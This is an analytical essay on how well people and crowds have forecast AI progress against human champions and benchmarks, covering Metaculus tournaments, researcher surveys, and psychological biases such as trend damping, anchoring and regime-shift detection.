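Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs and people forecast the same events, from elections to court cases and markets. Its users also gave a 19% chance that the best bot in one of its quarterly tournaments would beat the combined forecast of its human professionals before the third quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the professionals had kept their lead so far, so the users were right to favour the humans.

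The same announcement introduced a new benchmark and projected from its trend that AI would overtake the wider Metaculus community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

Progress since then has been at least that fast. An entry from the startup Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

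These results don't settle whether Metaculus' dates were right. Winning the Cup means beating each rival individually, but the projection was about the community as a group, and a combined forecast usually beats most of the individuals in it. Luck also plays a large part in a single season. Preseen placed third in the spring but missed the top five in the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the tournament wins to exhibition results. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

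People disagree about whether AI's progress in forecasting was a surprise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters have made good forecasts available more fully than almost anyone thought possible a year earlier. Both can be true if few people were extending the lines. The second article also reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a given election result would affect the stock market, than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

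### Grok against T1

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, should play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends, like Dota 2, is a video game for two teams of five. Under his conditions, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a screen, and would react and click no faster than a person. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted.

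The specialists backed the humans. Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), T1's star player, expected his team to win through instinct, teamwork and experience, according to Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk’s Grok 5 AI* (2025). Yiliang Peng, another well-known player, promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok (Sheep Esports, 2025).

They had not seen Grok 5 play, so their confidence resembles that of the Go professionals, but they had better reasons for it. OpenAI Five trained only on Dota 2 and still needed a restricted choice of heroes. Musk claimed that Grok 5 would learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, but general models have been slow at far easier games. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's game Pokémon Red in May 2026 only after about 112,000 steps over several months.

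International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* described the match as scheduled for 2026, but Musk's announcement had not set a date or line-ups. These predictions can be scored only if the match takes place.

### Smaller errors than at Go?

The table gives the Brier scores of the forecasts that stated a probability. It counts the 2026 Olympiad scores as correct.

| Question | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
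|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold at an Olympiad, 2022–2025 | Christiano, 2022 | 8% | yes | 0.85 |
| The same | Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | yes | 0.71 |
| The same | Manifold, July 2025 | 45% | yes | 0.30 |
| AI solves the hardest problem, 2022–2025 | Christiano, 2022 | 4% | no | 0.00 |
| Bot beats Metaculus' professionals by mid-2025 | Metaculus users | 19% | no | 0.04 |
| AI solves the hardest problem, 2026 | Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
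| Perfect Olympiad score, 2026 | Manifold, February 2026 | 62% | yes | 0.14 |

Every forecast from 2025 and 2026 scored much better than the superforecaster's 0.90 on AlphaGo. But the crowds of 2016 also did well, scoring 0.12 with their 65% for AlphaGo, and the Manifold traders did no better in 2025 or 2026. Most of the apparent improvement comes from comparing recent crowds with earlier specialists. Christiano, who had first-hand knowledge of the Olympiad, scored nearly as badly as the superforecaster, though he was forecasting much further ahead.

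The forecasters in the table who were wrong mostly underrated the machine, as forecasters did at Go. But always backing the machine would have been wrong at times too. In the week when two models reached gold level at the Olympiad, Dębiak beat a third model in Tokyo.

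## Do forecasts about AI err in one direction?

The experts who backed Kasparov in 1997, Lee Sedol in 2016 and the poker professionals in 2017 all underestimated the machine. These cases alone don't show that people systematically underestimate machines. An error is systematic if forecasts of a given kind miss in the same direction on average, when accurate and forgotten forecasts are counted too.

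### Why famous matches can't settle the question

A machine given a 20% chance should win one time in five, so a single upset shows very little about whether the forecast was too low. But if it had a 20% chance in each of three independent contests, it would win all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Three wins in contests picked in advance would therefore be good reason to think that 20% was too low.

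The real contests were not independent. Faster computers helped programs at every game, and AlphaGo and Libratus won within eleven months of each other. Forecasters also relied on some of the same reasoning. Schaeffer and the superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance both used the pace of progress in chess as a guide to Go.

Shared causes make a run of upsets more likely even if every forecast is sound. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new method works much better than outsiders can tell. If it does, the machine has an 80% chance of winning each of three matches; otherwise it has no chance in any of them. The right forecast for each match is 20%, but the probability that the machine wins all three is ¼ × 0.8³, or 12.8%, which is sixteen times the 0.8% it would be if the matches were independent.

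Nobody picked the three contests in advance, either. If the machine had a 20% chance of winning each of ten independent contests, it would win at least three about 32% of the time, and its wins would be the contests people talked about afterwards.

The usual examples are a biased sample because they are mostly forecasts made just before a machine first beat a champion, when anyone who backed the human was bound to be wrong. Someone who backed the world chess champion against a computer every year from 1957 would have been right for about forty years, until 1997, but hardly anyone wrote those forecasts down.

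Memory can exaggerate the surprise too. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, but the probability on public forecasting sites had been about 65%. Confident errors, such as Levy's remark about science fiction, are also more fun to repeat than modest successes, such as a survey median that missed by three years.

The table lists the main contests, with the favourite where forecasters named one.

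| Contest | Favourite beforehand | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Levy v Chess 4.7, 1978 | disputed | Levy |
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1996 | Kasparov | Kasparov |
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue |
| Poker professionals v Claudico, 2015 | professionals | professionals |
| Lee Sedol v AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee (specialists), AlphaGo (forecasting sites) | AlphaGo |
| Poker professionals v Libratus, 2017 | professionals | Libratus |
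| Ke Jie v AlphaGo, 2017 | AlphaGo | AlphaGo |
| Two Dota 2 teams v OpenAI Five, 2018 | OpenAI Five | both teams |
| Komincz v AlphaStar, live game, 2019 | none stated | Komincz |
| OG v OpenAI Five, 2019 | OG | OpenAI Five |
| Metaculus professionals v bots, to mid-2025 | professionals | professionals |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | none stated | Dębiak |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | none stated | OpenAI |

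If we go by the specialists for Lee's match, the human side was the favourite in seven of these contests, and the machine won four of those seven. If the machine had a 20% chance in each and the results were independent, it would win four or more only about 3% of the time. With a 35% chance in each, it would do so 20% of the time. Most people who backed the human never stated a probability, so we can't tell which comparison is fairer. The table suggests that forecasts lean towards the human, but the evidence is far too weak to prove it.

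### The 259 questions on Metaculus

A better test uses many questions that people answered before anyone knew the outcome. In the early 2020s a volunteer researcher collected all 259 AI questions on Metaculus and compared the crowd forecasts with the results so far. The researcher used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, so that the crowd got no credit for late answers to questions that events had nearly settled.

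Forty-one of the questions asked when something would happen, and only seven of those events had happened. Six of the seven came earlier than the crowd had predicted, but this is weak evidence that the crowd tends to predict dates that are too late. Most of the questions were about distant events, and the ones that have already happened will mostly be the ones that came early.

To get around this, the researcher also counted the events that had not happened. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Its forecasts implied that at least about six of these 11 would have happened, but only four had. The crowd's predicted dates therefore seem slightly too early when all the questions are included, although they seem too late when only the finished ones are.

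Another 41 questions were about whether a development would occur by a deadline. The crowd's forecasts implied that about 17 would, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But progress in AI tends to affect many questions at once, so the true chance is higher. More cautious forecasters, a quarter of the way up from the lowest forecasts, did much better. Their probabilities implied about 14 developments, which would have made the chance of 11 or fewer 25%.

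Some of these errors had little to do with technology. Sometimes a score didn't improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. In another case, researchers met the technical requirement but never submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. The median question lasted only 77 days, so they had little time to submit.

Sixteen further questions had numerical answers, and the errors on these were balanced. Eight results pointed to faster or less safe progress than the crowd expected, and eight pointed to the opposite. But the crowd was badly overconfident. Only two results landed in the middle half of its predicted range, when about half should have.

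Taken together, this evidence weakly suggests that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Metaculus later scored the forecasts on 64 of its yes-or-no AI questions and reported an average Brier score of 0.207, moderately better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It did not test whether the forecasts erred more in one direction.

### Benchmark scores since 2022

The clearest evidence of underestimation comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict developments related to threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

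Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
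|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters were further off on all four. Their Brier score for the Olympiad would be 0.95, worse than Christiano's 0.85 on much the same question. Over all the resolved questions, though, they were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering in their own field.

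The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They captured 0.01 million. So a general reluctance to predict technological change does not explain the participants' errors about AI.

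These four results are still weaker evidence than they seem, because they are not independent. Better language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, and language models also won gold at the Olympiad, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four forecasts wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a newer survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists and others who regularly make forecasts. In late 2025 the Institute asked them for the best score that AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

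A reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while each of the four best models before it had solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck might explain part of the jump. But the question asked for the best score on record, which is at least 33% even if luck helped, so the forecast was too low.

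A group that followed AI more closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exact on a benchmark of hard mathematics and another of machine-learning research. They were 7 percentage points too high on a test of fixing software bugs, about 13 too low on a test of using a computer, and 20 too low on a cybersecurity test.

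The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. So even a group that expected very fast progress made errors in both directions.

### Game milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

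Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker. For each milestone, the researchers gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) graded the answers six and a half years later. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 milestones to be met by then, and 10 had been. He also tested whether the forecasts erred in one direction. Making every predicted wait one and a half times as long worsened their Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.27, and shortening the waits by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. So the forecasts were neither too early nor too late overall.

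But the forecasters erred in both directions. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The next table shows the game milestones. Its dates and most of its grades come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander compared the 2016 survey with a repeat in 2022.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Met by early 2023? |
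|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | yes, in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | no |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | no |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 | no |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | no |
| Beat the best players at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | disputed |
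| Match a novice at a random game after ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | no |
| Explain its own moves | 2026 | 2031 | yes, in 2022 |

The 2016 researchers expected AI to reach four milestones by 2021, but it reached only the poker milestone on time. So AI researchers mostly expected too much of AI at games, in the same year that Go professionals underestimated AlphaGo.

Laboratories may have missed some of these dates because they didn't try. The researchers had been 90% sure that by 2022 a machine could win at Angry Birds, a mobile game about launching birds at targets. In the discussion of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore attributed the missed date mostly to a lack of serious attempts. The forecasts were about what would be feasible, but the graders could check only what someone had done.

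The grades also depended partly on judgment. Levermore first counted StarCraft as met because AlphaStar had beaten professionals, then changed his mind when a commenter noted that it had not surpassed the very best players. Grace herself thought DeepMind had probably met the Atari milestone, because its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark (*Atari early*, 2020). That would have been about six years early, but Levermore and Alexander both marked the milestone as unmet.

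When Alexander checked the 2022 survey in 2023, no milestone could have been late yet, because every median date was 2024 or later. He found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none had come on time or late, but this doesn't establish a complete reversal. The Metaculus dates had the same problem.

There is still strong evidence that the researchers surveyed in 2022 underestimated the speed of progress. For eight of the nine milestones, they had put the chance of arrival by the actual date below 10%. Some milestones had already been reached when the survey went out, including the poker victory, which the researchers expected in 2027, so these might have looked like trick questions. But Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.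 Because all five came from one system, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

The 2022 results also cast doubt on the 2016 success. The typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. If people tend to say a moderately hard task is about six years away whenever they are asked, they will look well informed in one survey and badly wrong in the next.

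### Reconciling the findings

A good deal of the disagreement comes from when the forecasts were made. In the older Metaculus questions and the 2016 survey, forecasts were slightly too fast or about right. Most of the evidence of underestimation comes from forecasts made since 2022, as language models improved very quickly. AI researchers also seem to have concluded that their own forecasts had been too slow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who put the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

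Over longer periods, forecasts do not err consistently in one direction. Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, and Levy's answer in the 1989 survey was 17 years too late. An underestimate that appears mainly in one period of rapid progress may not persist if progress slows.

Recently, the size of the error has depended on who made the forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of various groups against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype. Eighteen months is a short test, but superforecasters also underestimated AI by more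 than the experts did in the Institute's 2022 tournament.

Forecasts about AI's own forecasting ability fit the pattern less well. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test, by 2028, which was earlier than the other groups expected. Good Judgment, the company that represents many superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that this summary was very different from the full survey report. By July the Institute thought that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters. If so, the 2028 forecast may prove a little late, though AI would still have to pull ahead.

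The kind of expert also matters. The experts in the surveys mostly work on AI, whereas the specialists who backed Lee Sedol were mostly experts on Go. Knowing more about the machine may help, but Schaeffer and Coulom had both written leading game programs and still had doubts about AlphaGo.

The type of question probably matters most for matches. A milestone can be missed by its deadline because no laboratory tries, or because nobody publishes the result in the required form. This pushes outcomes towards "no" and makes forecasters look too optimistic about AI. The problem rarely affects popular benchmarks, because companies routinely report their scores. It affects scheduled matches even less, because the developers have already agreed to play and usually helped choose the date. A person could therefore be too optimistic that a machine will reach a milestone this year and too pessimistic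 about its chances in a match next month.

Almost all the evidence that forecasters favour the human in matches against machines comes from specialists' predictions about a handful of contests, which became famous because the specialists were wrong. Crowds on forecasting sites don't show the same tendency. They correctly favoured AlphaGo against Lee, and two years later wrongly favoured OpenAI Five.

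## Why do people underrate a system that is improving fast?

Specialists who predict a human win often know that the machine has improved, but underestimate how much the improvement will matter. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for such errors, but some of the surprise would occur even if everyone reasoned well, because steady gains in rating produce sudden changes in results.

### Steady gains and sudden results

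By the Elo formula, a program rated 800 points below the champion has an expected score of about 1%. The table shows how that score rises if the program improves slowly, by 50 points a year, or quickly, by 40 points a month.

| Rating relative to the champion | Expected score | Time at 50 points a year | Time at 40 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | start | start |
| −600 | 3% | 4 years | 5 months |
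| −400 | 9% | 8 years | 10 months |
| −200 | 24% | 12 years | 15 months |
| level | 50% | 16 years | 20 months |
| +200 | 76% | 20 years | 25 months |
| +400 | 91% | 24 years | 30 months |

The first 200 rating points add 2 percentage points to the program's expected score, but the 200 that bring it level with the human add 26. The score follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle, and flat again once the program is far ahead. The program takes eight years to climb the steep part, from 24% to 76%, at the slow rate, but ten months at the fast one.

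If the champion played the slower program ten times a year, the program would score fewer than three points on average in the first 80 games, although by then it would have closed half the gap. Someone who watched only its games against the champion would see a long run of defeats and later a reversal, and might wrongly conclude that the program had suddenly improved.

A program's progress is much easier to see against opponents of its own strength. A rating gain of 50 points raises its score against an equal opponent from 50% to 57%, but against the champion only from 1% to 1.3%. The improvement can therefore show up in its rating years before it shows up in its results against the champion.

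Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year in the 1980s. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, which put it about 120 points behind him. At the 1980s rate, it would close that gap in about two and a half years. Three newsgroup readers had predicted that ten years would pass between a computer's first win and its first match victory, which would have meant gaining only 12 points a year.

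The curve misleads only people who judge by results. Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, judged by ratings and still overestimated the wait by far, so his error needs another explanation.

### Misjudged exponential growth

One popular explanation is that people have poor intuitions about exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every period. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat such growth as if it followed a straight line.

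In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 each year and asked for its value in the tenth year. If the pattern continued, the answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half that number, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes a formula that fitted the answers well. The participants seemed to apply a constant growth factor, but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a quantity were about to grow 148-fold in five years, someone who did that would expect it to grow less than threefold.

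Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study flawed, partly because it treated continued exponential growth as the only correct answer, although a participant might reasonably have expected the growth to slow. But later studies found the same bias without relying on that assumption. In March 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been over the previous five days, so they had nothing to predict. Their answers rose almost in a straight line, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

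The way growth is described also affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, researchers told one group that an epidemic was growing by 26% a day and another that it doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Both groups should have estimated close to one million cases, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

Stango and Zinman linked the bias to real financial decisions. They used surveys that asked households how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might answer 20%, but the true annual rate would be about 35%, because the borrower owes less of the $1,000 each month. Households that underestimated the rate by more also borrowed more and saved less.

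The misperception of exponential growth explains less about matches than people often claim, because ratings don't usually grow exponentially. Chess programs' ratings rose roughly in a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on graphs and found that their extrapolations of straight lines were "precise and largely unbiased".

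Computer speed grew exponentially, but each doubling of speed adds a roughly constant number of rating points. Deep Thought's builders expected about 850 points from a thousandfold increase, or about 85 per doubling. A forecaster who followed ratings therefore did not have to predict exponential growth. The builders, who fully accounted for the growth in speed, overestimated the machine.

The bias could still mislead people who follow results, because the early part of the S-shaped curve is close to exponential. In the table, the program's score roughly triples every four years at first, from 1% to 3% to 9%. Someone who drew a straight line from 1% to 9% over those eight years would expect the program to take about 40 more years to reach 50%, but it would take eight.

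In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people badly underestimated growth shown on an ordinary scale but came much closer on a logarithmic one, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Elo ratings already work like a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster could probably avoid much of the bias by looking at ratings instead of scores, although none of these experiments involved games.

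### Expecting the trend to fade

A forecaster can also read a trend correctly but still expect it to slow down. Trend damping is the tendency to forecast less change than the past trend would give. In *Trend Damping* (2013), the psychologists Harvey and Reimers ran three experiments to find out why people do this.

In the second, 299 British participants saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and marked their forecasts for the next eight. Everyone received a small payment, and the most accurate received a bonus. The sales rose along straight lines of different steepness, with random variation added. The table compares some of the true slopes, in pixels per period, with the average slopes of the forecasts.

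| True slope | Forecast slope, little random variation | Forecast slope, more random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
| 4.6 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

The participants expected the steepest line to rise 13% more slowly than it had been, or 21% more slowly when the data varied more. Eggleton found in 1982 that noisier data increase this damping. But participants expected the shallowest lines to rise faster than before. They were nearly right about moderate slopes, which agrees reasonably well with Ciccione and colleagues.

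Participants' forecasts also depended on the other graphs they had seen. They continued a line with a slope of 3.8 at 3.34 when the other graphs were mostly shallower, and at 3.68 when they were mostly steeper. To check whether the mixture of graphs caused the whole effect, Harvey and Reimers gave each person in the third experiment only one graph. People still damped straight and accelerating trends. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people learn from experience how fast things usually grow, and adjust their forecasts towards that rate.

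On this view, damping is often sensible. Populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies tend to grow quickly at first and then level off near some limit. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison of statistical forecasts for 1,001 real time series, in which damping the trend made the longer-range forecasts more accurate. A later comparison with 3,003 series gave the same result.

In chess, Levy's 1986 extrapolation of program ratings gave a date three years too early, so allowing for some slowing would have helped. The median answer in the 1989 survey allowed for too much and was about three years too late.

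In 1989 Levy's own trend line left five years to go, but his personal answer was 2014, 25 years away, as if progress would continue at a fifth of its previous pace. A reduction of 13% to 21%, like the one in the experiment, would have turned five years into about six. Participants forecast only eight periods beyond the 50 they had seen, and people may damp more when they look further ahead, but ordinary damping still seems far too small to account for Levy's answer. Hyatt had a specific reason to expect a slowdown, since his program had trouble with passed pawns.

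Damping explains even less of what happened in Go. Bostrom extended the past trend without damping it, and his date was still far too late. Damping may have influenced the Go player who thought AlphaGo could stall, as earlier Go programs had. Harvey and Reimers describe an experiment by Keren that suggests how such experience might matter. He asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast exponentially rising food prices, and the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, damped the trend much less.

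Harvey and Reimers also found a small effect that resembles wishful thinking. People forecast higher values when the graph showed a company's profits than when it showed losses, but the difference averaged only about 2.5 pixels on a graph whose line had moved about 300. A professional who hoped the human would win might underrate the machine in a similar way, though on this evidence hope would change the forecast very little.

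### Anchoring on the last known result

Until Harvey and Reimers, researchers usually explained trend damping by anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. People start from a number they already have and don't adjust it far enough. A forecaster might start from the last point on a graph and add too little for the trend.

Harvey and Reimers tested whether people underestimate trends because they anchor on the last point and adjust too little. If so, people should underestimate every rising trend, however shallow. But participants expected a line with a slope of 0.6 to continue at 0.89, so they had adjusted too far. Anchoring on the last point therefore can't be the full explanation. Some researchers still favour a version of it. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* attributes damping to anchoring on the average of recent values and adjusting too little from there.

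These experiments don't settle whether anchoring affects match forecasts, because participants could see a trend across 50 points, while a match forecaster may have only one earlier result to start from. In 1997, Keene and Lake both predicted that the previous match's score would repeat. Polk judged Libratus partly by what he remembered of Claudico. Both cases fit anchoring, but they also fit forecasters who weighed the machine's progress carefully and got it wrong.

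The superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% to 10% chance left a better record of his reasoning. He started from about 1%, his estimate for the October version, and adjusted upwards, as the theory describes.

His adjustment was larger than it looks. If AlphaGo had the same chance in each of the five games and the results were independent, a 1% chance of winning the match means about an 11% chance in each game, or a rating about 370 points below Lee's. A 5% to 10% chance of winning the match means a rating 190 to 250 points below. He had allowed for a gain of 120 to 180 points in five months, which chess programs had needed two to four years to achieve. This added little to his forecast because, when a player is far behind, even a large rating gain only slightly raises the chance of winning a match.

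AlphaGo's 4–1 win implies a 240-point lead. From the superforecaster's starting point, that would be a gain of about 600 points, several times what he allowed for. But five games give only a very rough estimate of the lead, and he may also have underrated the October version. We can't tell how much of his error came from a poor starting point and how much from adjusting too little.

### Reacting too little or too much to a change

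AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was also a sign that the old pace of progress no longer applied. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used two bins of coloured balls to study how well people recognize such changes. A computer draws one ball at a time, starting from a mostly red bin. Before every draw, there is a fixed chance that it switches permanently to a mostly blue bin. Participants see each ball's colour and estimate the probability that the switch has happened.

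The right answer depends heavily on the setting. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a switch before each draw, and each bin has 90% of its main colour. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched is 69%. If the chance of a switch is only 2% and each bin has 60% of its main colour, the probability after a first blue ball is 3%.

Participants could see these percentages on the screen throughout. Massey and Wu predicted that people would focus too much on the balls and too little on the percentages, a bias they call system neglect. If so, people should be most prone to underreact in unstable settings with precise signals, where switches are common and each ball is informative. They should be most prone to overreact in stable settings with noisy signals, where switches are rare and a single ball means little.

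In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago underreacted in nearly every setting. In the most unstable and precise setting, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but they raised them by 12. In the most stable and noisy setting, they should have raised their estimates by 6 points but raised them by 2. The shortfall in points was larger in the unstable setting, as Massey and Wu predicted, but slightly smaller as a share of the correct change.

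The second experiment was a cleaner test because Massey and Wu chose the sequences of balls so that the right final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. The 32 participants tended to answer too high in the stable, noisy settings and too low in the unstable, precise ones.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the computer was more likely than not to be drawing from the blue bin. In the most unstable and precise setting, that probability averaged 90% when they first predicted blue. In the most stable and noisy setting, it averaged 11%. The 90% figure somewhat overstates how slow they were, because in that setting a single blue ball raises the probability from below 50% to at least 75%, so even a perfect forecaster would look slow. No similar effect explains why the students switched so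 early in the stable setting, though some may have been trying to guess which draws from the red bin would be blue.

Later work supports the pattern. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* fitted the same model to the estimates of 30 people in a brain-imaging experiment and found that it described their errors well. Feedback seems to help only a little. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, people improved during the first few of 18 rounds but then kept making the same kind of error, and people who forecast these matches get far less practice.

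Go in early 2016 resembled the unstable setting with precise signals. A well-funded team was changing its program every month, and a 5–0 win over a professional was a clear sign that something had changed. The Go professionals may well have underreacted. Kierulf's forecast fits this explanation especially well, because he expected a much stronger AlphaGo and still picked Lee.

But the people in the experiments could see the chance of a switch and failed to use it, whereas nobody outside DeepMind knew how fast AlphaGo was improving, as the Korean team's coach pointed out. A professional who backed Lee may have neglected the rate of improvement or simply guessed it wrong, and the forecasts alone don't show which. Massey and Wu also predict only that people will underreact more in one setting than in another, not that they will underreact in any particular case.

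Their work may also help explain why opinion swung against Lee after his first losses. A program's strength changes much less during a week of games than over five months of development, and two games are a noisy measure of how much better one side is. This resembles the stable, noisy setting, where people tend to overreact.

Massey and Wu built on research by Griffin and Tversky, who found that people give too much weight to how striking a result is and too little to sample size. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Four heads in five tosses favour the 70% coin by about 13 to 1, while 32 heads in 60 favour it by about 30 to 1, but people find the four heads in five more convincing.

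A 2–0 lead is also striking, as was OpenAI Five's exhibition win, which probably made forecasters overconfident before the 2018 Dota 2 championship. That win was weak evidence of superior skill, because an evenly matched team would win at least two games out of three half the time.

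## Why does a large, confident majority not correct the error?

About three-quarters of the Go players in the 2016 forum poll backed Lee Sedol against AlphaGo. Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that everyone makes. Go players had several reasons to misjudge AlphaGo in the same way.

### When averaging helps

Suppose n people each estimate a program's rating, and their errors vary with variance s², the average squared distance from the mean error. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance s²/n, so a hundred people reduce the typical error to a tenth. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

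s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula is the sum of the n variances of s² and the n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n². Adding forecasters shrinks the second term in the brackets but doesn't change r. With r = 0.6 and a hundred forecasters, the variance of the average is 0.604s². With two independent forecasters it would be 0.5s², which is lower. The table shows how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to.

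| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for normally distributed errors. Nobody has measured the correlation among Go players' forecasts, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.1 makes a thousand forecasters worth fewer than ten independent ones.

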